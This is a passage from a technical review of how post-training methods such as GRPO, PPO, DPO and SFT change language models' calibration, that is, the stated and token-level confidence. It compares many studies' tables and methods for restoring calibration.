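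### What GRPO does to discrimination

Xie and colleagues found almost no change in AUROC after GRPO, but Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found that it fell steadily during training while accuracy rose. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math on 20,000 mathematics problems and measured confidence as the average log probability of the tokens in a response.

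Their explanation starts with how GRPO weights responses. In the version they used, a response's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight responses are right, each right one gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A right response gets the same weight whether the model considered it likely or unlikely.

Wang and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, this is equivalent to increasing the average gap in confidence between right and wrong responses. AUROC depends instead on how many pairs are in the right order, and a larger average gap can go with a worse order:

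| Gaps in three pairs (right minus wrong) | Average gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.10 | 3 of 3 |
| +1.0, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.27 | 1 of 3 |

The second row scores higher under GRPO's objective. The theorem shows that GRPO need not improve discrimination, but it doesn't show that GRPO must reduce it. The observed decline in discrimination is a separate finding. Wang and colleagues attribute it to overfitting on easy problems, which makes the model more confident in both right and wrong responses.

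They then replaced the weights with ones that are largest for pairs in the wrong order, and ignored some responses whose rewards were probably misleading. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.78 with the new method and 0.63 with GRPO. The larger model's was 0.79 with the new method and 0.54 with GRPO. Accuracy with the new method was similar or better. Ignoring the misleading responses without changing the weights did not raise AUROC, so the weights are the likely cause of the difference. Reinforcement learning on correctness can therefore keep its gains in accuracy without this loss of discrimination.

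This is compatible with the Qwen3-4B result because the two studies test different kinds of ranking. Xie and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so a model could score well just by recognizing hard questions, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only responses to the same question. Wang and colleagues' GRPO run also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it began from models that had not been through GRPO in the same way as Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

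### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, the effect of training also depends on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mixture of mathematics problems. In SFT, the model imitated a larger reasoning model's correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, GRPO rewarded correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

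Researchers measured how concentrated the model's probability was on a few possible next tokens. To gauge confidence before the model reasoned, they took this value at the first token of the response and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. To gauge confidence after reasoning, they averaged the value over the whole response, then compared a vote among all responses with a vote among only the 10% most confident.

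| Qwen2.5-7B, average over four mathematics tests | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all responses | Accuracy, vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| After SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| After distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The AUROC of 0.320 is well below chance, so the model trained by reinforcement learning was usually more confident before problems it would fail than before those it would solve. Li and colleagues conclude that it is worse at judging difficulty. But a reliable reversal is still informative, because reversing the scale would give an AUROC of 0.680, the highest of the four. The first token of a solution is often a stock opening, and training may have changed how automatically the model produces such openings for reasons unrelated to its chance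 of success.

After reasoning, the same model had the most useful confidence. It started out nearly equally confident in its right and wrong solutions, and its confidence in them diverged once it had committed to an approach. The distilled model's confidence was informative early in a solution, but late in a solution the model was more confident when it was wrong, so selecting its most confident solutions lowered accuracy.

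Overall, SFT gave the most useful confidence signal during reasoning. Li and colleagues stopped solutions when the model's confidence in them fell too low. When this cut token use to 30% of the usual number, the SFT model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning peaked at 25.1% with half the usual tokens and fell to 22.9% with stricter stopping.

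Li and colleagues found that confidence was useful after reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with the decline that Wang and colleagues found, since both studies compared responses to the same question. But the studies used different confidence formulas and starting models, and filtering for the most confident 10% of responses tests only the top of the ranking. Three of the four tests Li and colleagues used are also small sets of competition problems. No experiment has applied both measures to the same training run.

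### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

A reward model may prefer responses that state high confidence, which can directly distort verbalized confidence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how this preference could arise. If the base model's confident responses tend to be correct, the reward model learns to favor a confident tone, and training then reinforces that tone.

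*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence. The experiment used pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses. High scores were 7 to 10 and low scores 0 to 3. When two responses were identical except for this number, the reward models consistently rated the one with the high score above the other, even if the response was the worse one of its original pair. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the models rated the worse response higher far more often than they did without the scores. The experiment changed only the number, so it shows a bias towards high stated scores but doesn't directly test confident wording.

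The researchers also compared two published models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. They asked each version to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after every answer to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The preference-trained versions gave mostly high scores, while the instruction-tuned versions they started from used a wider range.

To test whether the reward model's bias causes this, Leng and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. In the first, called PPO-M, they trained the reward model further on responses with added scores, so that it would favor a high score on the better response of a pair and a low score on the worse one.

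The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a reward r for what remains, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The model then receives

$$r+2\,(r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0.5. A response worth 1.0 receives 1.4 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.6 if it states 10%. A response worth 0 receives −0.4 with 90% confidence and +0.4 with 10%. High confidence therefore pays only when the response is better than average.

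They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B on about 20,000 prompts. For both new methods, they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. A further run used these requests with the original reward model. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first:

| Training after instruction tuning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
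| None | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence requests, original reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

The third and fourth rows give the clearest evidence about the cause, because those runs differ only in the reward model. When the original, biased reward model scored responses that included stated confidence, Llama learned to report near-certainty on almost everything, and AUROC fell almost to chance. If Llama was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence, which was about 0.997 in that run.

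Ordinary PPO had a smaller effect than Leng and colleagues suggest when they write that it worsened calibration compared with instruction tuning. It usually raised ECE slightly for Mistral-7B, but for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of the 12 combinations of test and prompt. Llama's accuracy rose by nearly five points, while its average confidence rose only from about 0.93 to 0.94. The instruction-tuned Llama model was already so overconfident that PPO could hardly raise its stated confidence further.

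The new rewards had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. A version of PPO-M adapted for DPO also lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

Neither method made the stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones on CommonsenseQA. PPO-C cut ECE to less than a quarter of the instruction-tuned model's, but its AUROC of 0.584 was slightly lower than that model's, so on this test it mainly taught the model to state lower confidence. Both methods are limited because they score responses using the reward model's preferences, without checking them against known answers. Some later methods that reward calibrated statements do make that check.

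## Asking post-trained models to state their confidence

A chat model whose output probabilities are overconfident may still give a reasonable estimate when asked how sure it is. Tian and colleagues tested this in 2023 on five models trained with RLHF: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat. The models answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, without answer options.

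In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked for only one guess and a probability between 0 and 1 that it was right. In other prompts, they asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and scored the guess with the highest probability. They sometimes asked for the answer first and the probability in a second turn. As a baseline, they measured semantic confidence from ten sampled answers to each question.

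Each cell in the table gives ECE for the ten samples, for one guess with a stated probability, and for four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
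| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

On TriviaQA, asking gpt-3.5-turbo to state a probability for one guess cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.140 to 0.068, and asking for two guesses cut it to 0.050. GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024 with one guess. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence halved the ECE in only 3 with one guess, all on TriviaQA, and in 8 with four guesses, although Tian and colleagues conclude that it often does so.

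On TruthfulQA, every model still had an ECE of about 0.35 or more with one guess, and Claude 1's was slightly worse than its baseline. When gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to choose among phrases such as "almost certain", both chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets, but their confidence did not drop nearly enough to match their lower accuracy.

### Lower numbers or better judgement?

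Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The method may work for a simpler reason. A model that lists four answers has to leave some probability for the other three, which lowers its highest confidence, and this is an improvement for any overconfident model.

Their AUC results fit this simpler explanation. AUC here is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as one discards the least confident ones. On TruthfulQA, going from one guess to four lowered AUC from 0.545 to 0.455 for gpt-3.5-turbo and from 0.573 to 0.473 for Claude 2, although ECE improved for both.

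Stating a probability for one guess gave a higher AUC than the ten samples in 8 of the 15 combinations and a lower AUC in 7. The largest gain was Claude 2's on TruthfulQA, from 0.319 to 0.573. Claude 1's AUC fell on all three datasets, including a drop from 0.915 to 0.839 on TriviaQA. Llama-2-70B-Chat's fell on TriviaQA and SciQ and rose on TruthfulQA.

These changes don't measure discrimination alone, because AUC also depends on accuracy. If a model's confidence carried no information, its AUC would equal its accuracy. The baseline answered with the most common of ten samples, which can be more accurate than a single guess. This may account for some of Claude 1's loss.

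Small changes to the request also affected calibration. On TriviaQA, gpt-3.5-turbo's ECE was 0.068 when it gave its answer and probability together, but 0.131 when it gave the probability in a second turn. On SciQ, reasoning in writing first and stating a probability in a second turn gave an ECE of 0.323, compared with 0.234 for the simple prompt.

### What ten samples can measure

Tian and colleagues relied on samples because the closed models did not provide token probabilities, but ten samples give only a coarse estimate. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, all ten samples will agree about 35% of the time, and the estimate will then be 1. They also tried twenty samples with gpt-3.5-turbo, but calibration did not meaningfully improve.

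Temperature scaling also can't adjust an estimate of exactly 1, since any power of 1 is 1, though it can adjust a stated 0.95. This may partly explain why one fitted temperature reduced the ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo's stated confidence on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084, but reduced the ECE of its sampled confidence only from 0.256 to 0.180.

The Claude models' default sampling settings also made the baseline look more overconfident than the models were. The researchers used each closed model's defaults, and Claude's drew each token only from the most likely tokens that together held at least 70% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.75 would therefore appear every time, so Claude's samples would agree more often than its probabilities warranted.

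The tables also include no stated confidence from a base model. The only base model in the paper is Llama-2-70B, whose log probabilities were generally better calibrated than those of its chat version. The results show that some chat models could state better-calibrated confidence than their samples implied, but not whether RLHF created, preserved or weakened this ability.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* later used the same one-guess prompt on five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared their stated confidence with real token probabilities. It kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, varied the text before the answer, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table gives averages over 20 combinations of model and dataset.

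| Confidence in the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence was worse calibrated on average than either set of token probabilities. Tian and colleagues found the opposite with their baseline. The models here were smaller and got most questions wrong in about half of the combinations, so habitually stating high confidence hurt their calibration more.

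In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the text before the answer clearly reversed whether stated confidence or token probability ranked answers better, as measured by AUROC. After the bare question, the average token probability of an answer was only 0.149, probably because chat models tend to begin with a full sentence instead of a name. After the prompt that asked for a short guess, it was 0.732. The instruction to give only a short answer accounted for most of the change in ranking. An evaluation that measures token probabilities after a bare question can therefore make stated confidence look like the better guide when it isn't.

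### Long solutions and short trivia answers

Müller and colleagues also tested stated confidence on the 685,000 long solutions they had collected to study agreement among answers. After each solution, they asked the model for the probability that the solution was correct, using the wording from Tian and colleagues. None of the twelve models was a base model, because base models could not follow the long tasks well enough.

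Most models stated one of a few high confidence values for nearly every answer. Among instruction-tuned models, stated confidence showed no correlation with accuracy in the calibration plots. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the difficult science tests GPQA and SciBench. Agreement among answers was well calibrated on the same solutions. P(True) failed in much the same way as stated confidence, with many values near 1. A fourth method multiplied the confidence scores of every token, which pushes the result towards zero in a long text. For example, 500 tokens with a score of 0.99 each give a product below 0.01.

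The finding that stated confidence hardly varied is better supported than the finding that its variation was uninformative. Müller and colleagues computed correlations across confidence bins, weighting every occupied bin equally. If a model states 95% for 2,400 of its 2,500 solutions, the other 100 can determine almost the whole correlation. Müller and colleagues also asked for confidence in a separate step after the written reasoning, a format that had given poor results with gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023.

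A small test of newer models on short answers gave much better results. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to give an answer and a confidence in the same reply. On 99 TriviaQA questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, with ECEs of 0.029 and 0.048. Using agreement with three further samples as the confidence measure gave lower AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790.

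These scores are based on very few mistakes, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Claude. Each of DeepSeek's wrong answers is in a ninth of the pairs that AUROC compares, so a single answer could change the score by up to 0.11. The agreement score was also coarse, because three samples allow only four values. But coarseness doesn't explain all of its failures, because all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's.

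The study also shows how much grading errors can distort a test of confidence. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right. Without this correction, any of these answers given with high confidence would have looked overconfident. They did not check by hand the answers marked right, so any grading mistakes among those remain.

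Even these models' stated confidence depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked again about the same answers, once for a probability from 0 to 100 and once for the probability of being wrong, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8. A system that sends answers below 0.8 to a person would have treated those answers differently because of the wording alone.

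### The same shift can improve or worsen ECE

Two 2026 studies asked base models to state their confidence as well, and they appear to disagree about what post-training does. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests. Each model picked an answer, and a second prompt then asked for the probability that it was correct. These are the results for Llama, with the base model first:

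| Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 |
| MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 |

The base model's average stated confidence was just under 50% on all three tests, and the tuned model's was about 91% on all three. Neither average rose or fell with accuracy. Instruction tuning improved ECE on ARC-Easy because 91% happens to be closer than 49% to the accuracy of 82%, and it worsened ECE on MMLU because 91% is too far above the accuracy of 68%.

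After tuning, all three models stated higher confidence on every test. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three, while the ECE of their answer probabilities rose in all nine. Answer probabilities were still better calibrated than stated confidence both before and after tuning, except for the tuned Llama on ARC-Easy, where the two tied.

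The tuned Qwen model is an exception to the usual overconfidence. On MMLU, its average stated confidence was 68.7%, slightly below its accuracy of 71.7%. Although these averages were close, its ECE was 0.298, so its stated confidence must have been far too high for some groups of answers and far too low for others.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made models' stated confidence less well calibrated. They asked their six pairs of base and post-trained models to give their confidence on MMLU as a percentage. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.393 for the base models and 0.608 for the post-trained models in their chat format. When the models instead used phrases from "very low" to "very high", average ECE was 0.340 for the base models and 0.501 for the post-trained models.

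The two studies can both be right, because they asked about different answers. Proskurina and colleagues had each model rate the answer it had chosen, which was usually correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had it rate all four options in turn, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong. Consider two models whose stated confidence never changes:

| Confidence stated for every answer | ECE if 82% of the rated answers are right | ECE if 25% are right |
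|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 91% | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Raising stated confidence from 50% to 91% improves ECE in the first setting and makes it much worse in the second, although the change adds no information about which answers are right in either. Both studies are consistent with a general rise in stated confidence after post-training. Neither reports AUROC for the stated numbers, so they don't show whether post-training changed how well those numbers separate right answers from wrong ones.

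### Learning how confidence sounds

One reason a model states 91% so often is that reward models give higher rewards to answers with high stated confidence, as the experiments with PPO showed. A model might also reproduce confident phrasing from its training text regardless of how likely its answer is to be correct.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for signs of this in OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and in a Llama 3.1 model post-trained with Tülu 3. For each test question, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the model's reply.

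They then estimated how strongly each example influenced the model's output by comparing gradients. A gradient describes how training on a piece of text would change the model. If the gradients for a training example and the test exchange point in similar directions, training on the example probably made the exchange more likely. The researchers compared every content example with every confidence example, for a total of 100 comparisons per question. They divided the number of comparisons in which the content example had the higher estimated influence by the number in which the confidence example did.

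The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B (content examples won about 59% of the comparisons), 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B (54%) and 0.78 for OLMo2-13B (44%). Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger 13B model may be copying the language of certainty instead of drawing on relevant facts.

They also measured the ratio at successive stages of post-training and found no consistent effect. Stages after SFT (DPO or RLVR) raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and the Llama model but not for the two OLMo2 models. Post-training seldom moved a model's ratio across 1, so the researchers suspect that pretraining largely determines which kind of text has more influence.

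This evidence is suggestive at best. The gradient for the test exchange covered the question, the answer and the request, as well as the stated number. When Xia and colleagues left the number out, the ratios barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means the method reveals little about why a model states 95% rather than 60%. A more direct test would be to remove the confidence-related examples, retrain the model and see whether its stated confidence changes.

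Measurements inside models also suggest that stated confidence is poorly connected to the model's internal information about accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It found well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in these activations, while stated confidence varied along another. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero too, so this is what we would expect if the model did not base its stated number on the internal estimate. The result doesn't rule out a more complicated link.

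### Higher confidence in its own answers

A chat model also states higher confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed this by placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. In the first version, the answer appeared as if the model had just given it, and the user then asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct. In the second, the user gave both the question and the answer in one message and asked about "the answer".

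On MMLU, the six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's, with every method of asking. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. For stated percentages, it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points respectively. Only one of the four options could be right, but the models' confidences in them added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the options appeared in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's.

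Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would predict the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. This would be partly reasonable in ordinary use, because these models picked the right MMLU option 58% to 83% of the time in their chat format, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the experiment put every option in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would have rejected, so an option's appearance there was no longer evidence that it was right. The resulting rise in ECE, 0.18 on average for percentages, therefore probably overstates the harm in normal conversations.

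The effect persisted when questions had no listed options. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a free-response version of MMLU, average stated percentages were 8 to 17 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 0.06 to 0.15 higher. The wording may have contributed, since it changed from "the answer" to "your answer" along with the answer's position.

The chat format cannot fully explain why post-trained models are worse calibrated than base models. When the post-trained models received a plain prompt with no user or assistant turns, their stated percentages still had an ECE of 0.549 on MMLU, compared with 0.393 for the base models.

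A different kind of experiment supports the idea that authorship matters. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models given a chance to change their first answer were more likely to keep it if they could see it. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, showing it made no significant difference. In that case, the model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% when it could not.

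Models also favour their own mistakes when they aren't told who wrote the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* inserted various answers into the models' replies without naming an author, and had the models generate only the probability that each answer was correct. Their stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones given by other models, and it tended to be higher for their own wrong answers. The knowledge that leads a model to a wrong answer can also make the model judge that answer correct, whoever appears to have written it.

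## Attempts to restore calibration, and what they show was kept

When researchers try to restore a model's calibration, what they use for the repair matters as much as how well it works. They should need little more than the model itself if post-training only distorted how it expresses its confidence, but if post-training erased the model's information about correctness, they have to bring that information in from outside, through labelled answers, a second model or more training.

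A model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so a lower ECE does not show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Showing this requires a Brier score below the one that constant confidence would give, or an AUROC well above 0.5.

### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, preference training tends to push the model's preference for it far above 70%. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

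To restore calibration, they trained the model with ordinary log loss to predict the letter of the correct answer. They trained on 3,000 labelled questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), and tested on 2,000 others from the same sources. For comparison, they fitted a single temperature to each model.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, fitted temperature | ECE, fine-tuned | Accuracy, before → fine-tuned |
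|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu version) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better than adjusting the temperature in every case, and it also lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge, a science test not in the training data. It did little harm to the models' general behaviour. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to the original's in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

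The temperature column is more informative than the fine-tuning results about what post-training keeps. Fine-tuning gave the models thousands of correct answers, so some of the improvement may be new knowledge. Adjusting the temperature adds no information about which answers are wrong, yet it removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE. Xiao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning also improved the ranking of answers.

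They also examine when restoring calibration must reduce accuracy. Their threshold is the accuracy of the most accurate perfectly calibrated model that current methods could produce. They call a model below this threshold "calibratable", because it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and a model above it "non-calibratable", because no perfectly calibrated model is that accurate. If the threshold were 60%, a reasonably trained model with 55% accuracy could have an ECE anywhere from 0 to 0.10 under their bounds.

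They place ordinary preference-trained models below the threshold because fine-tuning improved both calibration and accuracy. A second version of the fine-tuning, which also trained the models to predict the question text, was meant to push them above it. Accuracy rose to 83–85% for three of the models and to 60% for Vicuna. ECE was 0.047 to 0.099, higher than with the first version, despite an added penalty for miscalibration. When they trained on the penalty alone, the model guessed at random and had almost no calibration error.

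The threshold is best understood as a practical limit of this kind of training. Nobody has measured it, and it can't be a strict limit on calibration of the chosen answer. A model with 85% accuracy could give its chosen letter 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each on every question, which would bring its ECE to zero without changing any answers.

### Mixing the base and post-trained weights

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, repaired models without any training or labels. They mixed the parameters of a base model with those of its post-trained version. In the simplest form,

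$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{post-trained}}$$

so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the post-trained one. Their main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two instead of a straight line.

The table shows part of the path for Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy and ECE are for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The safety score comes from ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where a higher score is better.

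| λ | Accuracy | ECE | Instruction following | Hard mathematics | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the mixture is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has less than half the post-trained model's ECE. Hu and colleagues present such mixtures as better than the post-trained model on both accuracy and calibration, but this one follows instructions only about half as well as that model and has lost all of the safety improvement. At λ = 0.9, the mixture keeps nearly all of the post-trained model's skill at mathematics and following instructions, but its ECE is only a fifth lower and about two thirds of the safety improvement is gone.

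The trade-off can be better than this. For Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, λ = 0.9 cut ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 and left accuracy about the same. Hu and colleagues did not test that mixture's safety.

For Gemma, confidence rises gradually along the path from the base model to the post-trained one. If the model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 45% for the base model, 66% at λ = 0.4 and 93% for the post-trained model. This looks more like a gradual inflation of confidence than a sudden loss of information. However, the repaired calibration may have come from the base weights rather than from anything the post-trained model had kept.

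### Borrowing the base model's confidence

A base model can also be used to recalibrate a post-trained model without retraining it. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's answer-letter probabilities closest to the base model's. This method needs questions but no answer key.

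Fitting the post-trained models' temperature to the base models' confidence on all questions made the post-trained models underconfident. This happens because the two models sometimes choose different letters, and the base model's confidence then concerns its own answer. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of the questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the post-trained model 50%. A post-trained model that copied the base model's confidence perfectly would then be underconfident by about 4 percentage points overall. The fitting procedure adds to the underconfidence. If the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an even share of the probability, the best temperature for that question is infinite, which makes all the letters equally probable.

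Luo and colleagues therefore fitted the temperature only on questions where both models chose the same letter. This lowered the average ECE over MMLU's 57 subjects from 0.237 to 0.086 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.129 to 0.078 for Llama 3 70B. Temperatures fitted with labelled answers gave slightly higher averages, 0.097 and 0.084, although MMLU provides few labelled questions per subject to fit them on.

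A base model can also be used to calibrate an unrelated model. On MedMCQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.212. Temperatures fitted with small base models from Meta, Alibaba and Google reduced it to 0.080, 0.078 and 0.070, respectively. Each small model supplied only a single temperature, so any information about particular questions in GPT-4o's recalibrated confidence came from GPT-4o.

The most useful of these results for the question of erasure follows Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of Tülu 3, again on MedMCQA.

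| Stage | ECE, before → after repair | Brier, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

DPO added 0.10 to ECE and RLVR added almost nothing. After recalibration, the Brier scores at the three stages are nearly identical. Since the Brier score also depends on discrimination, DPO and RLVR seem to have removed very little of the information in the SFT model's letter probabilities. Luo and colleagues don't give the accuracy at each stage, so a gain in accuracy could be hiding some loss of information. The comparison also starts after SFT, so it doesn't measure the effect of SFT itself.

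In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to written answers. They fed the post-trained model's answer to its base model and used the average probability the base model gave the answer's tokens as the confidence score. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and five question sets, average ECE was 0.370 with the post-trained models' own token probabilities and 0.164 with the base models'.

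The results were much better on easier questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, using the base model's probabilities reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.453 to 0.246 on Natural Questions. A single temperature fitted with labels reduced ECE to 0.046 on Natural Questions and also gave a lower Brier score. The post-trained model's problem there was apparently mainly its general level of confidence. However, a fitted temperature is set for one group of questions. When Tan and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and used it on another, ECE was 0.089 higher on average.

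Both teams also report that accuracy among answers above a given confidence threshold rose after the repair. This could happen even if the repair didn't change how the model ranks its answers by confidence. If every confidence falls, fewer answers clear a threshold of 0.9, and those that do are likely to be more accurate. A fairer comparison would accept the same number of answers before and after the repair.

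### Where the base model stops being a good guide

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that borrowed confidence fails badly for reasoning models. They took five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and had the matching base models score their output, once with the reasoning included and once with only the final answer. They compared both scores with self-consistency, the share of 100 further samples that agreed with the answer. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the five models:

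| Dataset | Base model, answer only | Base model, with reasoning | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.490 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
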